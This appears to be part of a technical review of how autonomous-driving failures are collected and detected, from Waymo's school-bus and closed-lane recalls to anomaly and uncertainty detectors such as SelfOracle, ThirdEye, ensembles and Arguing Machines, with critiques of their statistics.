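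### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's recalls show how failures can be collected when most of the misbehaviour does not end in a collision. In many places in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm.

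The car hit nobody, and NHTSA learned of the incident from the media. It opened an investigation on 17 October with only this case on file, but thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet drove so much. In December it asked Waymo for more information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA learns of collisions more directly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a mandatory crash report prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

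Waymo had meanwhile noticed the school-bus problem through its own field monitoring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's notice of the recall to the regulator, also dates the first known event to 22 September. In that event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Neither document identifies this event as the Atlanta incident.

In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause of a rise in such events. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the driving system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make room.

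This failure would be hard for many detectors to catch. A school bus on a clear day is a familiar image, and a car that passes it slowly may not be on a collision course with anything. Past failures would also have helped little, because according to Waymo the behaviour first appeared with the August release.

The number of known incidents varied by source. NHTSA started with one incident, while Waymo's filing of 10 December listed 12 citations related to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations in that city alone, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. Austin's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so the district could find violations without a crash, a police officer or any data from Waymo.

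Even so, the violations were rare for the distance driven. Waymo's cars drove two million miles a week, or about 14 million miles in the seven weeks of citations, which is more than a million miles per citation. Collecting 2,549 citations at that rate would take about 3 billion miles. Citations miss many violations, so the real violation rate was higher, but a developer could not wait for thousands of examples of this one failure.

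Waymo installed a software fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the Austin school district's complaint that five of its 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured it about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. The district had documented 23 by late January 2026, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the December recall. Waymo also spent four hours testing two of its cars with seven school buses from different manufacturers, but two or three more violations followed, according to a trade article filed with the Oregon Legislature.

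The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one of the later incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the company's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

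In this case the driving system had already stopped the car and brought in a human, which is what a detector's alarm is supposed to achieve, and the human made the mistake. The car still misbehaved under a definition based on the whole vehicle. But someone who labelled the incident from the bus's video alone would blame the software, and a detector trained on that label would learn to treat a correct stop as the start of a failure.

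On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. This establishes that violations continued, but not that they became more frequent, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it and more people were watching for violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

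### Closed freeway lanes and police directions

Waymo's cars also kept driving into closed freeway lanes after a software fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 incidents from that spring. Six were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Its safety committee met the day after each of the two larger clusters of incidents and restricted freeway driving. Waymo does not say in the report whether it first learned of the incidents from its own monitoring, the police or road workers.

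Five of these incidents happened on one day and seven on another. If several cars entered the same construction site, their recordings would be nearly identical, and a detector could learn to recognise the site instead of the mistake. Researchers would have to put all recordings from one site in either the training data or the test data, not both, to avoid overstating the detector's performance.

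A developer could search its fleet's logs for more examples, but a search for cars that crossed a line of cones finds only cases where the perception software detected the cones. If a car did not recognise a construction zone, its logs may look like normal driving. For planned closures, the developer can instead compare the cars' routes with the road authority's schedule after the drive and label every entry into a closed lane, whether or not the software detected the closure.

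Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and made them slow down when they detected that they might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In an incident that led to the halt in freeway driving, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

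California then barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall, and at the end of the month it was still working on a remedy. None of the incidents in the new recall involved a collision or an injury. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents further incidents, but the driverless fleet no longer provides real examples for checking the next fix. Waymo will need to check it with simulators, closed tracks or test cars with safety drivers.

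On the same day, Waymo filed a recall over police directions at intersections, after a collision revealed the problem. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car presumably moved off once it could no longer see the officer. A data set built only from collisions could have included this failure, but none of the school-bus or closed-lane incidents that led to recalls. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, 13 days before filing the recall, which is too short a time to judge whether the update works.

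## Training a detector on normal driving alone

A robotaxi fleet may drive a million miles for each recorded violation, and nearly all of those miles are normal driving. Some detectors train only on normal driving. They learn what it looks like and raise an alarm when the current driving departs from it, so developers need examples of failures only to test the detector.

SelfOracle is the best-known example. It uses only the image from the car's centre camera, so engineers can run it beside a camera-based driving system without changing that system. Stocco and Calzana describe a driving network that has trained only on highways and then enters a narrow city street. The network outputs a steering angle as usual, with no sign of a problem in the angle itself. But a detector can measure how different the street looks from the training images.

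### How SelfOracle works

Developers carry out the first five steps before the detector goes into use. The detector repeats the sixth for every frame.

1. Record nominal driving. Stocco and Calzana drove ten laps of each of three simulated tracks in sunshine.
2. Train a network, usually an autoencoder, to reproduce the recorded images.
3. Pass the same images through the trained network and compute the reconstruction error of each.
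4. Fit a gamma distribution to these errors.
5. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε, such as 5%, and find the threshold θ that the fitted distribution exceeds with that probability.
6. During driving, average the errors of the last *k* frames and raise an alarm if the average reaches θ.

The fourth step fits a curve to the recorded errors because large errors are rare in nominal driving. If developers used the recorded errors directly, any threshold above the largest one would appear to have a false alarm rate of zero, but only because the recording was too short to contain a larger error. The fitted curve gives errors larger than any recorded a small but positive probability.

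A gamma distribution allows only positive values and has a longer tail on the right. For an error *e*, its density is

f(*e*) = β^α · *e*^(α−1) · exp(−β*e*) / Γ(α)

The shape α determines how lopsided the curve is, the rate β determines how tightly it is squeezed towards zero, and Γ is a standard function that makes the total probability 1. The mean is α/β. Developers choose the α and β that make the recorded errors most probable. Setting the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero gives two equations:

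β = α / (mean of *e*)

log α − ψ(α) = log(mean of *e*) − mean of log *e*

Here ψ is the derivative of log Γ. The second equation has no closed-form solution, so a computer finds α by repeated approximation (Newton's method) and then calculates β from the first equation.

Stocco and Calzana report a shape of 15 and a rate of 392 for a variational autoencoder and the steering network DAVE-2. The mean error is therefore 15/392, or about 0.038, and the standard deviation is about 0.010. The threshold is about 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for 1%.

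The paper's formulas contain a mistake that anyone reimplementing the method has to correct. The density treats β as a rate, but the estimation formula sets β to the mean error divided by α. That quotient is the scale, which is the inverse of the rate. In the example, the formula gives 0.00255 instead of 392, and using 0.00255 as the rate in the density would imply a mean error of almost 6,000. The mistake appears in both the preprint and the published version, but it probably affected only the write-up, because the reported value of 392 is a correct rate.

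The argument for choosing a gamma distribution also has a weakness. Stocco and Calzana assume that the error at each pixel follows a normal distribution, in which case the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution. The driving networks' images each contain 39,600 values (66 by 200 pixels in three colour channels). If the errors were independent and similar in spread, the shape parameter would be about 19,800 and the average error would hardly vary from frame to frame. A shape parameter of 15 corresponds to only about 30 independent values. Errors at neighbouring pixels evidently rise and fall together, so the gamma distribution is best understood as a convenient curve that happens to fit.

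The threshold also applies only to the network and images that produced it. One illustration in Stocco and Calzana's technical report uses a threshold of 0.025 and shows a sample frame from each of three laps, with errors of 0.014 in sunshine, 0.027 in light rain and 0.059 in heavy rain at night. Under the distribution in the worked example, more than nine in ten sunny frames would exceed 0.025.

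The results hardly changed for values of *k* between 4 and 15 frames. However, averaging makes ε a less reliable guide to the false-alarm rate a driver would experience. The fitted distribution describes single frames, but the detector compares an average with the threshold, and the experiments count alarms in windows of 30 frames. Setting ε to 5% could therefore produce a rate well above or below 5%, so developers have to measure the actual rate.

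### Results for five networks

Stocco and Calzana tried one LSTM and four autoencoders: the variational autoencoder, a simple one with a single hidden layer, a deep one with five fully connected layers, and a convolutional one, which uses small filters that preserve the layout of the image. The table combines the results for all three driving networks and lists false positives in altered conditions (rain, fog, snow and darkness) separately from those in sunshine. The last row is DeepRoad, an older method used as the baseline.

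| Detector | AUPRC | Recall at 5% setting | False positives, altered | False positives, nominal | Recall at 1% setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.320 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 55.9% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.312 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 59.7% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.301 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| LSTM | 0.329 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.255 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
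| DeepRoad | 0.159 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 20.9% |

The variational autoencoder flagged 405 of the 526 windows before a failure. The simple autoencoder came close and did slightly better at the stricter setting, so the more elaborate design brought little benefit here. Detection depends on the autoencoder copying unfamiliar images badly. The convolutional autoencoder did worst, perhaps because a network that copies fine detail well can also copy rain and fog that were absent from its training data.

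The LSTM had the best AUPRC but caught only one failure in ten. The AUPRC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the LSTM ranked the windows well and the fitted threshold was too high. Its nominal false positive rate, which was zero instead of the intended 5%, also suggests this. Stocco and Calzana treat the low nominal rates as evidence that the gamma distribution fits. That is reasonable for the three autoencoders with rates close to 5%, but the LSTM's rate of zero means its fit was poor. With a lower threshold, the LSTM might have matched the variational autoencoder.

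The stricter setting reduced the variational autoencoder's false positive rate to 0.2% in nominal conditions and 5.2% in altered conditions, but it also lowered recall by 21 percentage points. In the worked example, the two thresholds differ by only about a sixth, so many failures evidently followed images that were only moderately unusual.

When describing the method, Stocco and Calzana suggest false alarm rates of 0.1% or 0.01% as acceptable. In the experiments, the detector caught almost no failures when the rate was set below 1%. A car produces about 1,200 three-second windows an hour, so a rate of 4.6% means roughly 55 false alarms an hour in sunshine, and 0.2% still means two or three. The settings a driver would tolerate are therefore close to those at which the detector stops working.

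The preprint's introduction pairs the 77% recall with a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal driving, which is more favourable than its own table supports. The table gives a false alarm rate of 4.6% at that recall and 0.2% at a recall of 56%. The 1% figure may come from the stricter setting's target, which it matches. The version published in 2020 leaves out the claim.

### DeepRoad and DeepGuard

DeepRoad, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, is mainly a tool for testing driving networks with artificial weather, but it includes a check for unfamiliar images. The check passes each image through VGG19, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs. It reduces VGG19's internal values to three numbers and measures their distance from the same three numbers for training images. The code was not available, so Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version. They used 3,000 training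 images, five times as many as the original, and averaged the distances to the nearest 500.

SelfOracle had twice DeepRoad's AUPRC and 2.4 times its recall, and it took about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with DeepRoad's 45. The preprint also says SelfOracle was almost three times better on false positives, but the table contradicts this. In altered conditions, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder had a false positive rate of 11.9%, compared with 9.7% for DeepRoad, and in sunshine the two rates were close.

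The comparison also favours SelfOracle because its autoencoders learned from all 124,638 images, while DeepRoad's memory needs limited it to 3,000. DeepRoad also describes each street scene with only three numbers, which is very few. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against pretrained networks in general, and later work has used them with more success.

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) keeps SelfOracle's simulator, driving networks and gamma threshold, and adds automatic responses. An error just above 0.05 triggers a lane departure warning unless it passes quickly. From 0.059 the car also slows down, and from 0.069 it brakes to a stop and hands over to a human. With a variational autoencoder, recall was 80%, 84% and 94% on the three driving networks, with false positive rates of 13%, 15% and 10%.

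Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle, but they copied SelfOracle's figures from its paper instead of running it on their own recordings. The two methods are nearly the same, so the difference in performance could come from the recordings. They also report that the responses prevented 87% to 89% of the predicted failures. Slowing down in thick fog prevents crashes regardless of what triggers it, so much of that benefit may come from the braking rather than from well-timed alarms.

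### Features from pretrained models

Pixel errors are a crude measure of what matters on a road. Suppose a dog fills a 20-by-20-pixel square in a 66-by-200 image, or 3% of the picture, and the autoencoder gets each of those pixels wrong by half the full brightness range. The average error would rise only from 0.038 to about 0.045, well below the 5% threshold of 0.056. A change in the light over the whole scene could raise it more than the dog does.

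Recent detectors therefore compare images by their features, the lists of numbers that a large pretrained network computes to summarise an image. These networks were trained on millions of varied pictures, and images with similar content tend to get similar features. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested four families of these networks. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, DINO and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects that a text describes.

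The detector passes the images that trained the car's perception network through one of these models, which stays unchanged. It then models how the resulting features are distributed. The simplest option is to average them and measure how closely a new image points in the same direction. A Gaussian mixture describes the features as a sum of several bell-shaped clouds. A normalising flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation *g* from the features to a standard bell curve N. The probability density of a feature list *f* is then

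p(*f*) = N(*g*(*f*)) · |det J(*f*)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and its determinant corrects for the stretching and squeezing that the transformation causes. A low density means an unusual image. Keser and colleagues set the alarm threshold with a few examples of both normal and unusual images, so their method needs slightly more than normal driving alone.

Most of their tests use Cityscapes, a collection of street images from mostly German cities, as the normal data. The table shows how many unusual images the detector flagged when the threshold was set to flag 5% of normal ones. The results in both columns come from a normalising flow. The CLIP model is RN50x64, and the Grounding DINO model is the larger of the two tested.

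| Unusual images | CLIP | Grounding DINO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real objects lying on the road | 63% | 84% |
| Artificial objects added to the image | 57% | 98% |
| Light artificial fog | 33% | 64% |
| Dense artificial fog | 79% | 100% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 96% | 100% |
| Real rain | 78% | 65% |
| Real snow | 97% | 96% |
| Streets in India | 100% | 100% |

Simulated tests can overstate how well a detector handles real conditions. Grounding DINO caught every image with artificial raindrops on the lens but missed a third of the images of real rain, which had no drops on the lens. Pretraining on varied data helped most with unfamiliar objects. Grounding DINO caught 98% of the artificial objects, while a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, caught 47%.

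These percentages are not comparable with SelfOracle's recall of 77%. SelfOracle had to flag windows before a crash, whereas this test counts all unusual images, including those a driving system would handle well.

Other recent work also trains detectors on normal data but changes what they examine. *AD4AD* (2026) compares eight methods for detecting visual anomalies on AnoVox, a data set made for finding unusual things on the road. Its examples include maps that mark where the anomaly is in the image, with two successes and two failures for a method called Dinomaly. Location is useful because a sofa in the car's lane matters more than one on the pavement, and a single score for the whole image doesn't show where the sofa is.

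*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors in Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines several detectors, one of which detects unusual movement by predicting where each road user will appear in the next few frames. The prediction uses that road user's past positions, the apparent motion of its pixels and the whole image. A car that suddenly swerves on a clear day departs from the prediction, although the picture may look ordinary. This method would still have trouble with a robotaxi that drives around a stopped school bus, because the robotaxi makes the mistake while the bus and the children behave normally.

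*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives a language model a list of the objects that a vehicle has detected and asks whether points along the vehicle's path are prone to failures outside its normal operation. The paper includes versions of the prompt for cars, boats and flying taxis. Because the prompt covers danger as well as unfamiliarity, such a monitor could in principle ignore a strange but harmless billboard. But it can assess only objects that the perception software has found, so a wall with a road painted on it would cause no alarm if the software reported an open road.

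### Does unusual mean unsafe?

Detectors trained only on normal driving estimate how rare the current input is, but the brightened photographs showed that unusual inputs often cause no error. Rarity is a useful measure of risk only if the driving system fails more often on rarer inputs, and the strength of that relationship varies between systems.

A detector that looks only at the camera image gives the same image the same score whichever network is driving. If developers make the driving system better at handling fog, the alarms in fog continue and more of them are false. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder had similar recall on three driving networks, 76% for DAVE-2, 76% for Epoch and 81% for Chauffeur. But Chauffeur coped better with the bad weather, and only 121 windows preceded a failure, compared with 196 and 209 for the others. Precision was only 20% for Chauffeur, compared with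 33% for DAVE-2 and 32% for Epoch.

Unfamiliar but harmless scenes also explain why false positives rose from 4.6% in sunshine to 11.9% in altered conditions. Stocco and Calzana point out that light rain or fog often looked different without causing a failure. Better features do not solve this problem. With the threshold set to flag 5% of German images, a detector using Grounding DINO flagged every image from India, so it would raise alarms throughout a drive there whether the car was driving well or badly.

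Keser and colleagues tested whether unusual images produce more errors by running perception networks trained on German streets on the Indian images. The networks label each pixel as road, car, person and so on, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how well the labelled areas overlap the true ones. One network scored 43.6 on all the images, 46.9 on the most familiar half and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. Two other networks improved by about four to five points between the full set and the most familiar quarter. An image's rarity therefore helps predict errors, but four to six points is a small improvement for discarding three quarters of the images.

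The opposite failure, a driving mistake in a familiar scene, is more dangerous because the detector raises no alarm. SelfOracle's low recall on deliberately damaged networks showed this weakness. Advani tested for it in undamaged networks, including VAD, an end-to-end driving network that plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. By this definition, VAD failed on 1,606 of 5,119 frames.

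Advani fitted Gaussian mixtures to VAD's internal features on training scenes and scored scenes by how rare their features were, much as Keser and colleagues did with pretrained models. Features from the front camera gave an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, and features from the network's bird's-eye view of the scene gave 0.526. The same method did better on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes, with AUROCs between 0.636 and 0.729 for frames with large map errors. A small network trained on labelled failures reached 0.844 on VAD, so VAD's features did contain information about its failures that the rarity score mostly missed.

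The difference between the two tasks makes sense because unfamiliar road layouts are probably harder to map, which links map errors to rare inputs. Planning, however, can be difficult in common city scenes, such as a turn at a busy junction, and easy on a strange but empty road. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the detector had few very unusual scenes to find. But almost a third of the frames failed without any new kind of weather, and a detector of unusual inputs could not tell which ones.

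Such a detector is also harder to check without recorded failures. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) scores driving events by repeatedly splitting the data at random. Events that end up alone after few splits are treated as unusual. Most of the 100 highest-scoring events matched simple rules that served as substitute labels. This shows that the method finds the kind of driving the rules describe, but not that those events were dangerous.

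Still, detectors trained on normal driving have two advantages over those trained on failures. They can respond to a hazard that appears in no failure record, whereas a detector trained on past failures may give it any score. They also depend less on one version of the driving software, so an update that changes how the car fails doesn't make their training data obsolete. But if developers add fog to the driving system's training images and retrain the detector on the same images, the detector stops flagging fog even if the car still drives badly in it.

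These advantages suit the narrower job of recognising when a car has left the conditions its developers prepared it for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) surveys methods for this, including one that groups CLIP features into clusters and treats an image outside all of them as unfamiliar. It describes these methods as only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data between components, and the driving model's speed and outputs.

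## Using the driving model's uncertainty and internal signals

Some detectors examine the driving network itself. They measure how much its steering varies under small random changes, which pixels affect its output, or what patterns its internal values form. Unlike detectors that examine only the camera image, they can respond to weaknesses in the network, so in principle they could expose a mistake even on a road that looks entirely familiar. However, they require extra computation, and most need access to the network, which outsiders rarely have.

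### Several answers to one image

A steering network such as DAVE-2 outputs a single angle, with no indication of how reliable it is. Two methods produce a set of angles for the same image and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout builds on a training technique. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at every step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off before the car drives. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same image through the network *T* times. Each pass switches off different neurons and gives a slightly different angle *y*ₜ. The mean is the steering command, and the variance is the uncertainty score:

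μ = (1/*T*) Σ *y*ₜ

σ² = (1/*T*) Σ *y*ₜ² − μ² + 1/τ

The last term allows for noise in the training data. It is the same for every image, so it does not affect which images rank as most uncertain.

A deep ensemble consists of *N* networks of the same design. Engineers train them on the same images but start each from different random weights. The score is the variance of their answers:

σ² = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ₙ − μ)²

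The table shows two invented examples with five networks. Negative angles steer left.

| Scene | Five steering angles | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar bend | 4.8°, 5.1°, 5.0°, 4.9°, 5.2° | 5.0° | 0.02 |
| Obstacle ahead | −6°, 7°, −5°, 8°, 1° | 1.0° | 34 |

In the second scene, four of the five networks would steer around the obstacle, but their mean points almost straight at it. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) describes this danger, which can be detected from the variance but not from the mean.

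Both methods assume that training makes the predictions agree on images similar to the training images, but not necessarily on other images. But networks trained on the same data can learn the same mistake, and then the variance stays low while the car drives badly.

The two methods also differ in the computation and storage they need. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times per image, whereas an ensemble runs several networks once each, and engineers must train and store all of them. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports timings for both on a desktop processor with versions of DAVE-2. Monte Carlo dropout took 13.6 milliseconds per image with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128. An ensemble took 2.5 milliseconds with five networks and 17.7 with fifty. The fifty networks used 1.37 GB of memory,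 about twice as much as Monte Carlo dropout.

This overhead is small because DAVE-2 is only about 4.7 MB. Current end-to-end planners are much larger, and running five copies of one takes roughly five times the computation per frame.

### Crash warnings from Monte Carlo dropout

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested Monte Carlo dropout in Udacity's simulator with 128 passes per image. They trained two versions of PilotNet (also called DAVE-2). The first output a steering angle, while the second divided the steering range into 200 steps of 0.25° and gave each step a probability. At about 15 mph, the first crashed twice a lap on average and the second up to once, so the researchers had crashes to study without adding bad weather.

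The version with probabilities allows a more informative score than the variance, called mutual information. It uses entropy, H(*p*) = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the probability is spread over many steering steps:

mutual information = H(average of the passes) − average of H(each pass)

High mutual information means that the passes contradict each other. Suppose half the passes assign probability 1 to going left and the other half assign probability 1 to going right. Their average is an even split with an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, while each pass alone has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. If every pass instead gives even odds, the mutual information is zero.

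In the first test, the researchers drew the predicted angle as a straight line on each of 200 images and labelled the angle unsafe if the line left the road. Mutual information separated unsafe from safe angles with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the other network's variance.

Next, Michelmore and colleagues recorded the mutual information at set times before crashes and during normal driving. It predicted crashes best about three seconds ahead. At the chosen threshold, they flagged 73% of the moments before a crash and 28% of the normal ones. The 73% is the recall, and the share of alarms followed by a crash could be much lower. If one moment in a hundred came three seconds before a crash, only about one alarm in forty would be correct.

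In the first five crashes, the score first passed a threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before the crash. More than a quarter of normal moments were also above the threshold, so some of those early crossings could be due to chance.

The 2019 study also used the alarms to control the car. In CARLA, a car approached a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. The detector sampled many versions of the network's weights and calculated the share whose steering was close to the chosen command. If the share fell below 70%, the car slowed down, and if it fell below 60%, the car braked and handed over to a human. High mutual information also slowed the car. In unfamiliar conditions, the probability of a safe run rose from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the car still drove safely and never stopped to hand over.

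This result came from variational inference, which learns a bell curve for each weight and is related to Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers also set the thresholds after seeing how the network's uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle, so with a different hazard the uncertainty might not rise enough to cross them.

The guarantees in the study's title concern the sampling. To estimate the share within an error θ, except with probability γ, the detector needs

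*n* > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

samples. An error of five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 samples per image. Even then, the guarantee covers only how well the samples measure the network's confidence, and a confident network can be wrong.

### ThirdEye and the pixels that affect steering

Stocco and colleagues designed ThirdEye to work with a single, unmodified driving network. ThirdEye calculates an attention map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering angle. For a network *f* and image *x*, the map is the derivative ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*. Because this derivative fluctuates sharply, ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image, calculates a map for each and averages the maps. In one example from normal driving, the bright areas of the map follow the two edges of the lane. A few seconds before a failure, much of the brightness is in the background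 instead.

ThirdEye can reduce each map to a score in three ways:

- the average brightness of the map
- the average change from the previous map
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps from nominal driving

It takes the highest score in each one-second window and, like SelfOracle, fits a gamma distribution to scores from nominal driving. It sets the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 5%. In the paper's formula for the change score, increases and decreases cancel out and the result can be negative, which a gamma distribution does not allow, so the code presumably uses the size of the change.

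With the change score, ThirdEye flagged 98% of failures three seconds ahead, but 56% of its alarms were false. The table breaks this result down by cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% | 30% |
| Milder weather | 94% | 33% |
| Damaged driving network | 100% | 69% |
| Average | 98% | 44% |

In the same test, SelfOracle had an average recall of 75% and a precision of 27%.

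ThirdEye's recall on damaged networks was 100% or nearly so at one, two and three seconds before the failure, but this is weak evidence that attention maps can predict when a network will fail. Stocco and colleagues explain that these networks are uncertain all the time. The study measured recall on maps from the damaged networks before failures, but counted false alarms on laps by a healthy network. A detector that raised an alarm throughout every damaged lap would therefore have achieved the same recall without any extra false alarms. The result is good evidence that attention maps can distinguish a badly trained network from a good one.

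### The 2024 comparison

Grewal and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on the recordings from the ThirdEye experiments, and counted 265 failures in them. They trained new versions of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 images of sunny conditions. For Monte Carlo dropout, they tried seven dropout rates and nine settings for the number of passes. For deep ensembles, they trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. The detectors used one-second windows and thresholds set with a gamma distribution, with target false alarm rates from 5% down to 0.001%.

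The table gives averages over the three causes of failure. The first two columns of figures also average over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Recall 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 83% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 64% |
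| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 82% |

The ensembles did best. In severe weather, the ensemble of 50 caught every failure at all three lead times without a false alarm. In milder weather, it caught 100% of failures two seconds ahead but 70% three seconds ahead. Monte Carlo dropout caught almost as many failures, but nearly two thirds of its alarms were false, and more passes did not help. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long per image as an ensemble.

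The absence of false alarms is based on very little driving, as Grewal and colleagues list only three sunny laps without failures, one for each cause of failure. They used these laps to set the thresholds and apparently also to count false alarms. If so, the low rate is partly a result of how they set the thresholds. The ensemble of five had a precision of 100% on the damaged networks one to three seconds before a failure but only about 42% in severe weather, although both figures are based on false alarms in ordinary sunshine. The researchers also chose the best settings and thresholds using the same failures on which they report results, which favours the methods with the most variants to choose from.

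The uncertainty scores came from newly trained networks that scored existing recordings, not from the networks that drove the car. When a damaged network let the car drift towards the edge of the road, the ensemble measured how much the predictions of several undamaged networks differed for the resulting images. This is a legitimate way to build a detector, but it is closer to outside observation than to a measure of the driving network's own uncertainty. Using separate networks would also explain how the ensemble could detect a fault that none of its members had.

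The comparison also reversed an earlier ranking. In the ThirdEye paper, ThirdEye beat SelfOracle on the F3 score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall:

F3 = 10 · precision · recall / (9 · precision + recall)

ThirdEye scored 85% there and SelfOracle 57%. In the 2024 comparison, SelfOracle scored 75% and ThirdEye 66%. Grewal and colleagues used the same recordings, but they matched the windows to the actual frame rate instead of using 15 frames throughout, and gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold. If such choices can change which detector scores higher, small differences between detectors in this simulator are weak evidence that one is better. All these results come from one small steering network on simulated tracks, and uncertainty scores can shift when images come from a real camera.

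### Comparing Autopilot with a second network

On real roads, researchers usually cannot run a commercial driving system with dropout on or train copies of it. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, avoided the problem by training a separate steering network and comparing its output with that of Tesla's first-generation Autopilot. Their data covered 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas, with 6,500 disengagements.

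The second network receives the changes between video frames over the last second and outputs a steering angle. The detector limits both systems' angles to 10° either way, divides them by 10, and adds up the differences over 30 frames, or one second:

disagreement = Σ |Autopilot's angle − second network's angle| / 10°

An alarm follows if the total exceeds 10, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3°.

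The detector distinguished windows around a disengagement from other windows with 90.4% accuracy. Fridman and colleagues describe this as predicting whether a disengagement will happen in the next five seconds, but their disengagement periods ran from five seconds before the event to one second after it. The human may already have been steering in that last second, which would make disagreement with the second network easier to detect.

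They also sampled equal numbers of windows from disengagement periods and other driving. In the full data, the five seconds before each disengagement make up only about 2% of driving time. If the detector misclassifies 9.6% of each kind of window, about one in six flagged seconds would precede a disengagement, and it would wrongly flag more than 300 seconds of every hour.

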